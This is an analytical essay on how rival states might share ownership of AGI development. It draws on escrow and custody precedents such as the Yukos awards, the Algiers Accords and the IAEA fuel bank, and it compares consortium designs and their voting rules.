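The earlier arithmetic on cross-holdings assumed that each side owned part of the other's industry, but in Bostrom's American example only one side may own a stake. Let *V* again be the value of the winning industry. If B owns a fifth of A's industry and A owns nothing in B's, then B gets *V* by winning and 0.2*V* by losing, while A gets 0.8*V* by winning and nothing by losing. The financial gain from winning is therefore 0.8*V* for each side, a fifth less than it would be without the stake. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will seize the stake after winning, B's expected payoff from losing falls to 0.1*V* and its gain from winning rises to 0.9*V*. The military advantage of winning,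 *M*, is the same in every case.

Bostrom says present participation is "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts." He expects a country like China to pursue its own projects even if it had invested heavily in American companies and was fairly confident that Washington would respect its property, because the United States might still refuse to sell its best AI abroad.

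His defence is that a rival facing a purely national American project, or a closely held private company, has even stronger reasons to build its own. Shares might slightly reduce the urgency or scale of its effort. He can also imagine them being decisive if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe, because a state that already wanted to stop would still have some share of the gains. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and judging by the arithmetic, it would probably be modest. In the catastrophe case, fear would be the state's main reason to stop, and the shares would reduce what it gave up by stopping.

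### The Yukos awards

The Yukos case is a severe test of what the law can do for shareholders when a host state refuses to pay. Yukos was Russia's largest private oil producer. According to *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, the Kremlin drove the company into bankruptcy between 2003 and 2006 with multibillion-dollar penalties for alleged tax arrears, without openly nationalising it. It did so partly to move the assets to Rosneft, a state company, and partly to punish the main shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, for his politics.

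Three companies that had held most of the shares in Yukos took Russia to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. Russia had signed the treaty but never ratified it. In 2014, arbitrators in The Hague found that Russia had expropriated Yukos, and they issued three awards in the shareholders' favour (Rogers, Beale and colleagues, *The Yukos Saga Continues*, 2025). The awards totalled about $50 billion.

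An award like this orders the state to pay money but does not give back the oilfields. If the state ignores it, the winners have to ask courts in one country after another to seize the state's assets there. Russia fought them in each country. A Dutch court struck down the awards in 2016 (The Moscow Times, 2025), and the shareholders had to win them back on appeal. In 2020 Russia's Constitutional Court in effect allowed the country to ignore the awards, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The Dutch Supreme Court finally upheld them on 17 October 2025, about nineteen years after Yukos collapsed.

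That ended the dispute in the Netherlands, but the cases elsewhere continued. In London, the High Court rejected Russia's objections on 2 March 2026, though Russia escaped enforcement of the roughly $50 million in costs that the arbitrators had added (BCLP, *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*, 2026). Russia appealed, and in October the Court of Appeal made it put up nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it might not pay if it lost (Simson, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*, 2026). In the United States, an appeals court had let the enforcement case resume (Michelman & Robinson, *D.C. Circuit Clears Way for $50 Billion Yukos Enforcement to Resume*), but in November a federal court in Washington put it on hold again (Dreid, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*, 2026).

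A win in one country may not settle the same point in another. Another company from the Yukos group, Yukos Capital, won a separate award in Switzerland, and the Swiss courts rejected Russia's challenge to it in 2022. But an English judge has let Russia argue again that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Foreign Set-Aside Rulings Do Not Automatically Bind The English Courts On Enforcement* (2026) explains.

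By March 2026 the former majority shareholders of Yukos had collected €1.6 million, from the auction of 18 Russian vodka brands, according to onvista's *Ex-Yukos-Aktionäre setzen Milliardenanspruch durch* (2026). The debt with interest had passed $65 billion by then, so they had recovered about three cents for every thousand dollars owed.

Larger Russian assets exist but are hard to seize. The Russian central bank estimates that the Belgian depository Euroclear holds about €200 billion of the bank's money, counting lost earnings. The European Union froze the money after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which warns other states that a rival can freeze wealth they keep in its territory. A Brussels court refused in March 2026 to let former Yukos shareholders seize Russian assets at Euroclear, and their appeal continues, according to the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ in *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют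 российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). OSW points out that central bank property has special legal protection.

The shareholders have also pursued Russian land in London. *Russia's London Land Targeted In $66B Yukos Award Fight* (Beaver, 2026) reports that Russia told a court on 30 November 2026 that its land in Kensington is immune from enforcement because British sanctions have thwarted its plans to develop the site commercially. Creditors can generally enforce debts against a state's commercial property more easily than against its other property. If Russia's argument succeeds, the sanctions will have protected the land from Russia's creditors.

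A host may also profit from delay. The debt grew from $50 billion in 2014 to $65 billion in 2025, or roughly 2.4 percent a year. A host that earns more than that on what it took gains by prolonging the case, even if it expects to pay in full.

A stake in an American company would probably be safer than the stake in Yukos was. The United States has far more to lose than Russia if investors stop trusting it, and has a great deal of commercial property abroad. A rival state is also a stronger creditor than a group of holding companies, because it can seize the host's assets on its own territory without a foreign court's approval. But delay would be a problem even with a much more honest host, because an AI lead could matter within months, and compensation paid two decades later would not restore the security of a state that had fallen behind.

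### How open AI shares are now

AI shares are becoming easier to buy, but buyers gain little control. Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026, the step before a first public sale of shares. The company's voting rules resemble Bostrom's share classes, with founders and a trust in the strongest positions.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the public will buy Class A shares with one vote each, which together will carry 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters. The seven founders will control the other 50.1 percent through a single Class F share. A trust holds one Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A foreign fund that bought a fifth of all Class A shares would therefore cast just under 10 percent of the votes on general matters, and the trust would still choose most of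 the directors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, that they and the employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust takes over only when enough founders have left. He also finds that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. With that much cash, it has little need for a rival state's money, and so little reason to fight its own government for permission to accept it.

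Some foreign states hold stakes in American AI companies. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among its investors in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. The Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Gulf investments show that American AI companies will take money from foreign governments, but they are a poor guide to how the US government would treat Chinese investment, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are US security partners.

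The main gatekeeper for rival states is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. According to Bostrom (2025), it can block a foreigner from taking control of a company, and sometimes from buying even a significant minority stake. It can also approve a purchase on conditions such as a cap on foreign ownership or limits on the investor's votes and access to information. He accepts that investors from countries under sanctions, or on bad terms with the United States, might need special waivers. A Chinese state fund approved on those conditions would have a claim on dividends but would not learn more about what the laboratory was building.

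## Escrow and neutral custodians

In escrow, one or both parties hand an asset to a custodian, a third party that holds it under a written agreement and may release it only when agreed conditions are met. Until then, neither party can take it back alone. Escrow sets the asset aside before a dispute begins, whereas the former owners of Yukos had to search for Russian property to seize after they won their case.

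### What a custodian adds

A trust resembles escrow, but a trustee manages property for the benefit of named people and often has to use judgment, for example about when to sell, while an escrow custodian should have almost nothing to decide. A guarantee sets no asset aside. The guarantor promises to pay if somebody else fails to, so the creditor still depends on the guarantor's willingness to pay.

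A frozen account keeps its owner from using the money, but the government that froze it decides when to unfreeze it. On 17 June 2026, for example, after a war that began in February, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that left the release of Iran's restricted funds to later talks (Gibson Dunn, *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, 2026).

Rivals gain something from a custodian that they can't get by swapping deposits directly. In a direct swap of cash, a side that cheats keeps its rival's deposit, which makes up for losing its own. A custodian takes that prize away, unless the cheat can capture the custodian by force, pressure or a friendly court. Let *q* be the chance of this. As before, *G* is the temptation to cheat, *V* the value of continued cooperation, *K* the size of each deposit and *p* the chance that a cheat forfeits its own. Each side does better to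 keep the deal if

*p* × *K* + *V* ≥ *G* + *q* × *K*

Each deposit therefore has to be at least (*G* − *V*) / (*p* − *q*). The earlier invented figures, with *p* at 60 percent, give these minimum deposits:

| Chance that a cheat captures the custodian | Calm times (*G* = 100, *V* = 40) | Crisis (*G* = 150, *V* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 | 233 |
| 10 percent | 120 | 280 |
| 30 percent | 200 | 467 |
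| 50 percent | 600 | 1,400 |
| 60 percent or more | No deposit is large enough | No deposit is large enough |

Five choices largely determine *p* and *q*: who the custodian is, where the asset is held, what legal immunity it has, what event releases it, and who certifies that the event has happened.

### Money for hostages

Iran and the United States used an escrow in January 1981, when neither would move first. Iran was holding 52 Americans after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, and the United States had frozen Iran's assets. Each government told Algeria, the go-between, that it accepted the terms. These appear in the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and its attached documents, together usually called the Algiers Accords.

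The United States would move Iranian cash, gold and securities worth $7.955 billion into accounts at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. Iran would then release the 52 hostages. Once Algeria's government certified that all of them had safely left Iran, its central bank would tell the Bank of England to pay out. $3.667 billion would repay loans from groups of banks, and $1.418 billion would stay in escrow to cover other debts and disputes. Iran's central bank would get the remaining $2.87 billion immediately.

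Until Algeria issued the certificate, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. But if the United States gave notice and the hostages left within those 72 hours, the payment still went ahead, so Washington could not recover the hostages and then cancel. If the notice period ended without a certificate, the money went back to the United States. Amending the escrow required the written consent of all four signatories: the US government, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the central banks of Iran and Algeria. The assets reached London on 20 January 1981, according to an award by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), and the hostages left Iran the same day.

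This was an easy event to certify, since it only required checking whether 52 named people had left the country. London was a less obvious choice, because Britain was a close American ally. Iran probably accepted it because the account was in Algeria's name and most of the money would be there only briefly.

The accords also created a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims between the two countries, with three members appointed by Iran, three by the United States and three chosen by those six. An escrow called the security account, which had to last for decades, guaranteed that Americans who won awards against Iran would be paid. It began with $1 billion of Iranian money, and Iran had to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

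A Dutch bank managed by the Netherlands' central bank held the account, which had strong legal protection. In an exchange of notes, Overheid.nl's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), the Dutch and US governments agreed that creditors could not seize the funds in either country. They also gave the bank immunity from most lawsuits over its role and barred it from investing the money in the United States or Iran.

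Iran topped up the account for years and then stopped. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), the balance fell to about $254 million on 5 November 1992 and stayed below the minimum. Iran argued that the remaining balance was enough to pay every remaining claim, and that the United States had never had to post any security. The United States cited a December 1980 message in which Iran had offered a guarantee that would "never drop below $500 million."

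In 2000, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found Iran in breach but issued no order because it expected Iran to comply. Iran still did not pay. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Tribunal asked Iran to pay and acknowledged that it had no power to enforce its decisions. By then Iran could say that it had paid every award against it and that no American private claim remained unpaid.

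The money Iran had already deposited served its purpose, but nobody could force Iran to add more, even though it had a legal duty to do so. Rivals who share AI assets should therefore deposit at the start the amount needed for a crisis, rather than rely on later top-ups.

The Tribunal has survived much worse relations than those of 1981. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* discusses reports that Iran has filed a new claim there over American military operations since early 2025. A related Iranian claim from 1996 is still pending, so a quick ruling is unlikely.

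### An order sent under occupation

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, a bank for central banks, has unusually strong legal protection. Its founding charter of 1930, which rests on a treaty, makes deposits in its care immune from seizure and expropriation in peace and war. But the BIS's *Introductory note* on its wartime gold dealings explains that it had no vaults of its own and kept central banks' gold elsewhere.

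Some of Czechoslovakia's gold was in a BIS account at the Bank of England. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak National Bank ordered the BIS to transfer part of it to an account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS carried out the order and now describes this as one of its most controversial decisions. It says the order later turned out to have been given under duress. According to an article reposted by CIBUK, a British campaign group, the amount was 23.1 tonnes and the Germans threatened the Czech directors with death. Because the Reichsbank's account was also at the Bank of England, Germany could take ownership without moving the gold.

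The gold was worth £5.6 million at the time. About £4 million of it went to banks in the Netherlands and Belgium, and the rest was sold in London (Quinn 2013). Czechoslovakia lost more than 45 tonnes of gold in all in 1939 and 1940. After the war, an Allied commission recognised its claim to a share of the recovered gold, but American pressure delayed the return until 1982 (Michalek, *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*).

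Legal immunity did not help because nobody seized the gold. The depositor's own bank requested the transfer, and a custodian of an ordinary deposit needs nothing more. The BIS learned about the threats only later, but the occupation was public knowledge when the order arrived. An escrow should therefore suspend a depositor's instructions when such a public event occurs, without waiting for proof that officials were threatened. Shares need the same protection, since they also change hands through an entry in a register.

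### Uranium with written conditions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, owns a stock of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The uranium can fuel power reactors but would need much more enrichment for use in a bomb. The stock reassures countries that they can get fuel in a political dispute, so they have less reason to build their own enrichment plants. It has a neutral owner and written conditions for release, but it is not quite an escrow because no country has deposited the uranium as security for a promise.

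A country can buy from the stock only if its supply has been disrupted and it can't get fuel elsewhere. It must also have a full inspection agreement in force and no issue about its inspections before the IAEA's Board of Governors, according to the IAEA. The Board agreed these conditions in advance. The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets them and keeps the Board informed, so member states don't have to vote on each sale during a crisis. The Board could still exclude a country by taking up an issue about its inspections.

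Setting up the stock took nine years. The Board approved the plan in December 2010, and donors including the United States, the European Union and Kazakhstan gave $150 million to cover 20 years of operation, according to NucNet. The Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015) reports that in June 2015 the Board approved the agreement with Kazakhstan and another with Russia for transporting the uranium. The final delivery arrived on 10 December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*.

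Kazakhstan runs the site under its own safety and security rules, while the IAEA owns and controls the uranium. Kazakhstan has little reason to seize the stock because it mines more uranium than any other country. This fits Williamson's advice to choose collateral that the holder has little use for. The arrangement seems sound in principle, but it remains untested because no country is publicly known to have drawn on the stock.

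### Custody imposed by the host's court

In the Nexperia dispute, a court in the host country took control of a foreign owner's shares without the owner's agreement. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group. In September 2025, the Dutch government barred Nexperia from making major changes to its assets, operations or staff for a year because it feared the company's technology and production would move to China, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). A Dutch business court then suspended the Chinese chief executive and put the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under independent management.

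China responded with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese operations, which disrupted supplies to carmakers. After talks in November 2025, the Dutch government suspended its order and China let supplies resume. But Wingtech did not get its votes back (The Standard, *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*, 2026). In February 2026 the Dutch court kept its measures in place until a formal investigation ends.

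Control of Nexperia's votes did not bring control of its production in China. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). In October 2025 the Chinese units stopped obeying headquarters, and have since found local suppliers. They also built their own information systems after staff lost access to their accounts in March 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*.

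In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). In August a court there froze stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth 2.14 billion yuan, until August 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) notes that unless the court lifts the freeze, any settlement splitting off the Chinese business would have to wait until then. It also reports that Wingtech's revenue fell more than 90 percent in the first half of 2026. Wingtech's auditor could not verify 57 percent of the company's assets, most of them inside Nexperia businesses that Wingtech can't access.

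The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. Nexperia had sued Wingtech for $2 billion in Amsterdam. According to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, Wingtech said the court-appointed managers had offered to leave it the Chinese business and only a minority stake in the rest, which it called expropriation. The managers deny planning to split the company but intend to look for investors, Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports.

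The Dutch measures may have been justified, since a court has to protect a company if its owner is stripping it of assets. But they gave China no reason to see the custodian as neutral. Wingtech had not agreed to the managers, the court belonged to the country that had just intervened, and Wingtech had no specific step it could take to get its votes back.

### A specimen escrow for AI shares

Suppose that Country B's state fund owns a fifth of Meridian, the AI company in Country A, and A's state fund owns a fifth of Lantern, the leading AI company in B. Each stake is worth 100. A could cancel B's shares in Meridian's register whoever held them, and B could do the same at Lantern. To make this expensive, each government also deposits gold worth 180. Each side then has 280 at risk, the amount in the table for a crisis with a 10 percent chance that a cheat captures the custodian. An agreement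 could read as follows:

1. **Custodian.** Central banks from three countries, none of them allied with A or B, hold both deposits. Any release needs the agreement of two. They pass on dividends but may not vote, sell or lend the shares.
2. **Place.** The gold lies in three vaults, one in each custodian's country. Those countries protect it by treaty from seizure and lawsuits, and give the vaults protection like an embassy's.
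3. **Trigger.** A government forfeits its deposit if it cancels, dilutes or forces the sale of the other side's shares, or if its laws block a dividend for more than 60 days. Sanctions are no excuse.
4. **Certifier.** Each government appoints one member of a panel, and those two choose a third. If they can't agree within ten days, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses. All three members must live outside A and B.
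5. **Deadline.** The panel rules on a complaint within 14 days. Either government may leave on 12 months' notice, but remains liable for anything it does before the notice runs out.
6. **Deadlock.** If the panel reaches no majority, both deposits stay locked and dividends stop. A reserve certifier, named when the governments sign, then decides alone within another 14 days. If the reserve certifier also fails to decide, everything stays locked until both governments agree in writing.
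7. **Duress.** No depositor can move anything by its own instruction. If foreign troops occupy its capital or its government falls by force, the custodians ignore its messages until the panel finds that a free government has confirmed them.
8. **Payment.** The custodians compensate the injured side for its measured loss and give the rest of the forfeited deposit to a relief fund named in advance.

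If A cancelled B's stake, for example, B would receive 100 from A's deposit and the relief fund would receive the other 180. B would have little reason to invent a breach, because a successful complaint would only replace what it had lost.

The trigger covers what a host does to shares, but not sabotage or theft of model weights. A panel would struggle to prove within 14 days who was behind a cyberattack. Sabotage would also reduce the value of the saboteur's own stake, which the ban on selling stops it from selling first. The escrow would do little to deter theft, because a state that secretly copied Meridian's weights might do little damage to Meridian's share price.

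The deadlock clause is the hardest to get right. If a deadlock returned each deposit to its owner, a government that had cheated could recover its gold by telling its panel member to resign. If the accused side forfeited its deposit instead, the accuser would have a motive to wreck the panel. Locking both deposits keeps either side from winning quickly by causing a deadlock, though a government that cheated still keeps whatever it gained from the breach. The Algiers Accords could provide for the money's return if the exchange failed, because failure would have left the hostages in Iran and both governments roughly where they had started.

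Bostrom's open global investment, the most detailed plan for AI shares discussed so far, uses overseas holding companies and foreign-held keys to give outsiders legal claims or a veto over computing. It does not include an escrow that holds shares and releases them when a certified event occurs. The specimen comes from the four cases and does not reproduce any published AI agreement.

### Why weights and chips fit less well

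Model weights are poor collateral, even when a neutral custodian holds them, because the depositor can keep a copy. The custodian would also need to check that it had received the real model. The surest test is to run the model, which requires expensive computers and gives the custodian's staff a chance to steal it. If a copy leaks, the custodian can't undo the damage by returning the original.

Chips avoid the copying problem, but they lose value as they age. If they lose a third of their value each year, a deposit worth 100 is worth 67 after one year and 44 after two. Keeping it at full value would require the kind of regular top-ups that Iran stopped making. Idle chips also earn nothing, but a custodian that runs them becomes a computing company with customers and its own reasons to keep the machines. Anyone who seizes working chips can also use them immediately.

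Gold does not deteriorate in a vault, and shares can earn dividends while a custodian holds them. The uranium stored in Kazakhstan also needs fairly simple care, although the IAEA must periodically recertify its 60 cylinders to keep them ready to ship. For computing, by contrast, partners would do better to give a custodian one part of a split cryptographic key than to have it store weights or chips.

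### Whether anyone would be neutral enough

The most serious objection is that no custodian would be neutral towards a large stake in the world's leading AI company. The Netherlands had no interest of its own in the money when it looked after Iran's security account under the 1981 terms, but in 2025 it intervened in Nexperia because it cared about the company's technology. Belgium, where Euroclear holds the Russian central bank's frozen money, also shows that a country can be a reliable custodian for decades and then take a side when a dispute affects its own security.

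The best response is to use several custodians, limit their powers and give them assets they have little use for. Suppose each of three custodians has a 10 percent chance of giving in to a cheat. If those chances are independent and a release needs two signatures, the chance of a wrongful release falls to 2.8 percent. Splitting custody protects the gold less, because each government could still seize the bars in its own vault, though one seizure would take only a third of them. Shares that the custodians can't vote or sell would give them neither money nor control over any model.

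The weak point is the assumption that the three custodians are independent. The United States or China could threaten all of them at once, by cutting their banks off from dollars or their exporters off from Chinese buyers. A cheating party's chance of capturing all three might then be nearly as high as its 10 percent chance of capturing one. Choosing custodians that depend on different countries for trade and defence would help, but few countries can resist pressure from either power for long.

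The reply is good enough for non-voting shares and moderate amounts of gold, where a custodian gains little by cheating and both rivals want it to stay honest. It is much weaker for model weights, because a custodian could copy a leading model and use it, yet still return the original when asked.

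## Jointly owned AGI projects and their voting rules

A custodian can keep shares or gold out of both rivals' hands, but it can't decide which model to train or when to release it. States that want a say in those decisions would have to form a consortium, an organisation they own and govern together. Researchers have published several designs, which differ on whether rivals should be members from the start. Most include little detail about voting and even less about how a member would leave.

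### Members and outsiders

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, made an early proposal for a single secure research centre that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would stop everyone else from training a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, according to an estimate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, argues that a worldwide cap on computing would free the consortium's researchers from racing anyone.

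MAGIC would include rivals from the beginning. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the treaty, and want an early promise that every other country may join. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would lose access to advanced chips. The proposal has no voting rules or procedure for leaving.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would also start with the rivals, but only the United States and China. They argue that because a model is software, the country that is ahead could let the other catch up by handing over a copy, but neither would believe that the other was sharing its best model. They propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, funding the merged laboratory from both treasuries and keeping it the best in the world, so that each government would know its rival had nothing better. The laboratory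 would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

An equal split would require the United States to give up a large share of its computing capacity. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts AI computing capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 231,000 in China. Dividing the whole stock equally would move the equivalent of 424,000 H100s to China, or 39 percent of the American total. The real figure would be lower because only the chips that run models would need dividing, but Washington has tried for four years to stop transfers of this kind.

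The joint laboratory also only partly removes the original doubt. Goldstein and Salib don't propose a ban on national projects, so either government could send good researchers to the joint laboratory and keep better ones at home. They propose offering the highest pay and the most computing power at the joint laboratory, which might work if both governments really put most of their AI money into it.

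In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after an international satellite organisation. The United States would found it with eight allies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that more likely. Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

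Countries that stayed outside the project but obeyed the same limit would be "in good standing". They would receive some of the equity, access to certain models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose AI-related trade.

The *Blueprint* is a plan for middle powers that fear depending on American or Chinese models. It excludes both countries but wouldn't ban anyone else's project. Abecassis and colleagues want member states to oversee managers who can act quickly, but leave the details to the founders. European countries have agreed on a joint laboratory with over €1 billion in initial funding, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The *Blueprint* projects that the leading training run of 2027 will cost $2.8 billion,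 so the laboratory will need much more money to compete on scale.

| Design | Members at the start | Other frontier projects | Votes | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state, including the US and China | Banned worldwide | No rule | No rule |
| Joint US-China laboratory | The US and China | Allowed | No rule | No rule |
| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies; China may join later | Members need permission | By equity, states only | No rule |
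| *Blueprint* | Middle powers, without the US or China | Allowed | Left to the founders | No rule |
| US-led allied partnership, from *Domestic frontier AI regulation* | The US, its allies and companies | Absorbed later | The US decides after consulting | Members may withdraw |

MacAskill's is the only plan detailed enough to test with numbers.

### Fifty-two percent of the equity

Under his plan, the United States holds 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent goes to states in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23 percent is sold in stages to governments, companies and individuals. Votes are proportional to equity, but only states can vote.

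A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include what values and limits to build into the models, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

If states bought all of the 23 percent and every share voted, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points for a major decision. The nine founders together would have 67 percent, just over two-thirds, and could outvote the rest of the world, but only if all nine agreed. Even if China bought the whole 23 percent and won over every state in good standing, it would have only 33 percent on its side, slightly less than it would need to block a decision.

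If companies buy the 23 percent, or if nobody has bought it yet, only 77 percent of the equity votes. The United States then has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to meet the two-thirds requirement by itself.

| Equity that votes | Total | US share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0 percent |
| All except the 10 percent for states in good standing | 90 | 57.8 percent |
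| All except the 23 percent for sale | 77 | 67.5 percent |
| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6 percent |

The United States would fall back below two-thirds if other voting states bought a small amount of the equity for sale, just over 1 percentage point if the states in good standing vote or just over 11 points if they don't. But the shares go on sale gradually, so the American position would be strongest at the beginning, when the project picks its contractor and writes the first rules for its models.

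In that period only the founders' rule would restrain the United States, which would need the support of five of its eight partners. Four of them are its English-speaking intelligence partners and the other four are important to the chip industry. Neither group has five members, so every major decision would need support from at least one country in each. This would limit American power, though several of these countries depend on the United States for their defence. China would have no say under the founders' rule, because a later member's refusal does not count.

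### What the draft treaty leaves out

MacAskill's appendix contains a plain-English draft treaty with looser rules. It requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the founders' rule.

Amending the treaty and deciding whether a country is in good standing are both major decisions. With 67.5 percent of the votes, the United States could therefore rewrite the treaty alone, or declare that China had lost its good standing and the equity that comes with it. The omission of the founders' rule may be a slip, since Forethought presents the whole note as work in progress. A real treaty would have to include the rule and require six founders to agree to remove it.

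The draft is also unclear about who votes. It makes votes proportional to equity and excludes only companies and individuals, which suggests that states in good standing would vote even though they are not members. But it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Who votes determines whether the United States would fall below two-thirds of the vote after 1 percentage point of outside buying or after 11.

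It has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may then leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a treaty to build AGI implies such a right.

### Intelsat and the shrinking American vote

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes in detail a precedent for jointly owned AGI projects. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to jointly own a global system of communications satellites. Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic, including long-distance domestic calls. Counting domestic calls helped the United States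 because it had territory in Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and a cap on newcomers' votes prevented its share from falling below 50.5 percent.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the 12.5 points fell to 8.5 if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

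A veto that expires is a sensible way to prevent budget deadlocks, and an AGI consortium could copy it for decisions about buying chips or paying staff. It would be a bad rule for releasing a model, because waiting 60 days does not make a model safer if members can't agree that it is safe.

Permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and, after a transition, ended the management role of Comsat, the American company that had run the system. The United States had accepted this prospect from the start in exchange for quick and favourable interim terms. Everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, and by 1973 the country already had what it wanted most, a system that reached developing countries.

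MacAskill copies this two-step approach with an interim treaty, to be followed by permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the timing could hurt the smaller members. Intelsat's partners renegotiated as the leader's advantage was shrinking, whereas an AGI project might renegotiate just after the leader's advantage had become overwhelming. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance is growing. A better treaty would set the lower American share and its starting date in the first agreement, so the smaller members would not need to win it in a second negotiation.

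Intelsat's record also provides little evidence about rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed outside and in 1971 set up a competitor, Intersputnik, which remained small. Most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so Moscow had little to gain from an international system. The United States, for its part, avoided negotiating through the United Nations partly because it feared Soviet delays. The armed forces used separate satellites for their classified traffic. Intelsat is good evidence that allies will accept weighted votes for a valuable technology, but it is no evidence that weighted votes would survive a crisis between the United States and a member like China, whose AI industry is far stronger than Intersputnik ever was.

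### Eurodif kept Iran's money and its uranium

Iran, one of the partners in Eurodif, fell out with the host country, France. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded the company in 1973 to run a plant in southern France that would enrich uranium for power stations. Sweden left the next year, before the plant was built, and in 1975 its 10 percent stake passed to Iran, which was then friendly with the West. Iran held the stake indirectly, through its 40 percent share of a French-Iranian company that owned a quarter of Eurodif. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards construction and expected a tenth of the plant's output.

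After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its orders and stopped its payments. Eurodif claimed damages and asked French courts to freeze the repayments France owed on the loan. In 1984 France's highest civil court ruled that Iran's immunity as a state did not necessarily protect money tied to the commercial venture in dispute. Iran wanted its loan back, and later also its share of the uranium, which France refused to deliver.

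France repaid part of the loan in 1986 and 1987, while trying to free French hostages held in Lebanon by groups linked to Iran. The two governments settled the rest in December 1991, and the repayments totaled roughly $1.6 billion including interest. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited this experience ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

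Iran kept its shares through a revolution and twelve years of dispute, but lost the supply it had invested to get. The host had the plant, the product and the courts. Iran had also paid most of its money before the first delivery, so it had little left to withhold. A state that bought a tenth of an AI project in the hope of using a tenth of its computing power could likewise keep its shares but have no access to the computing power.

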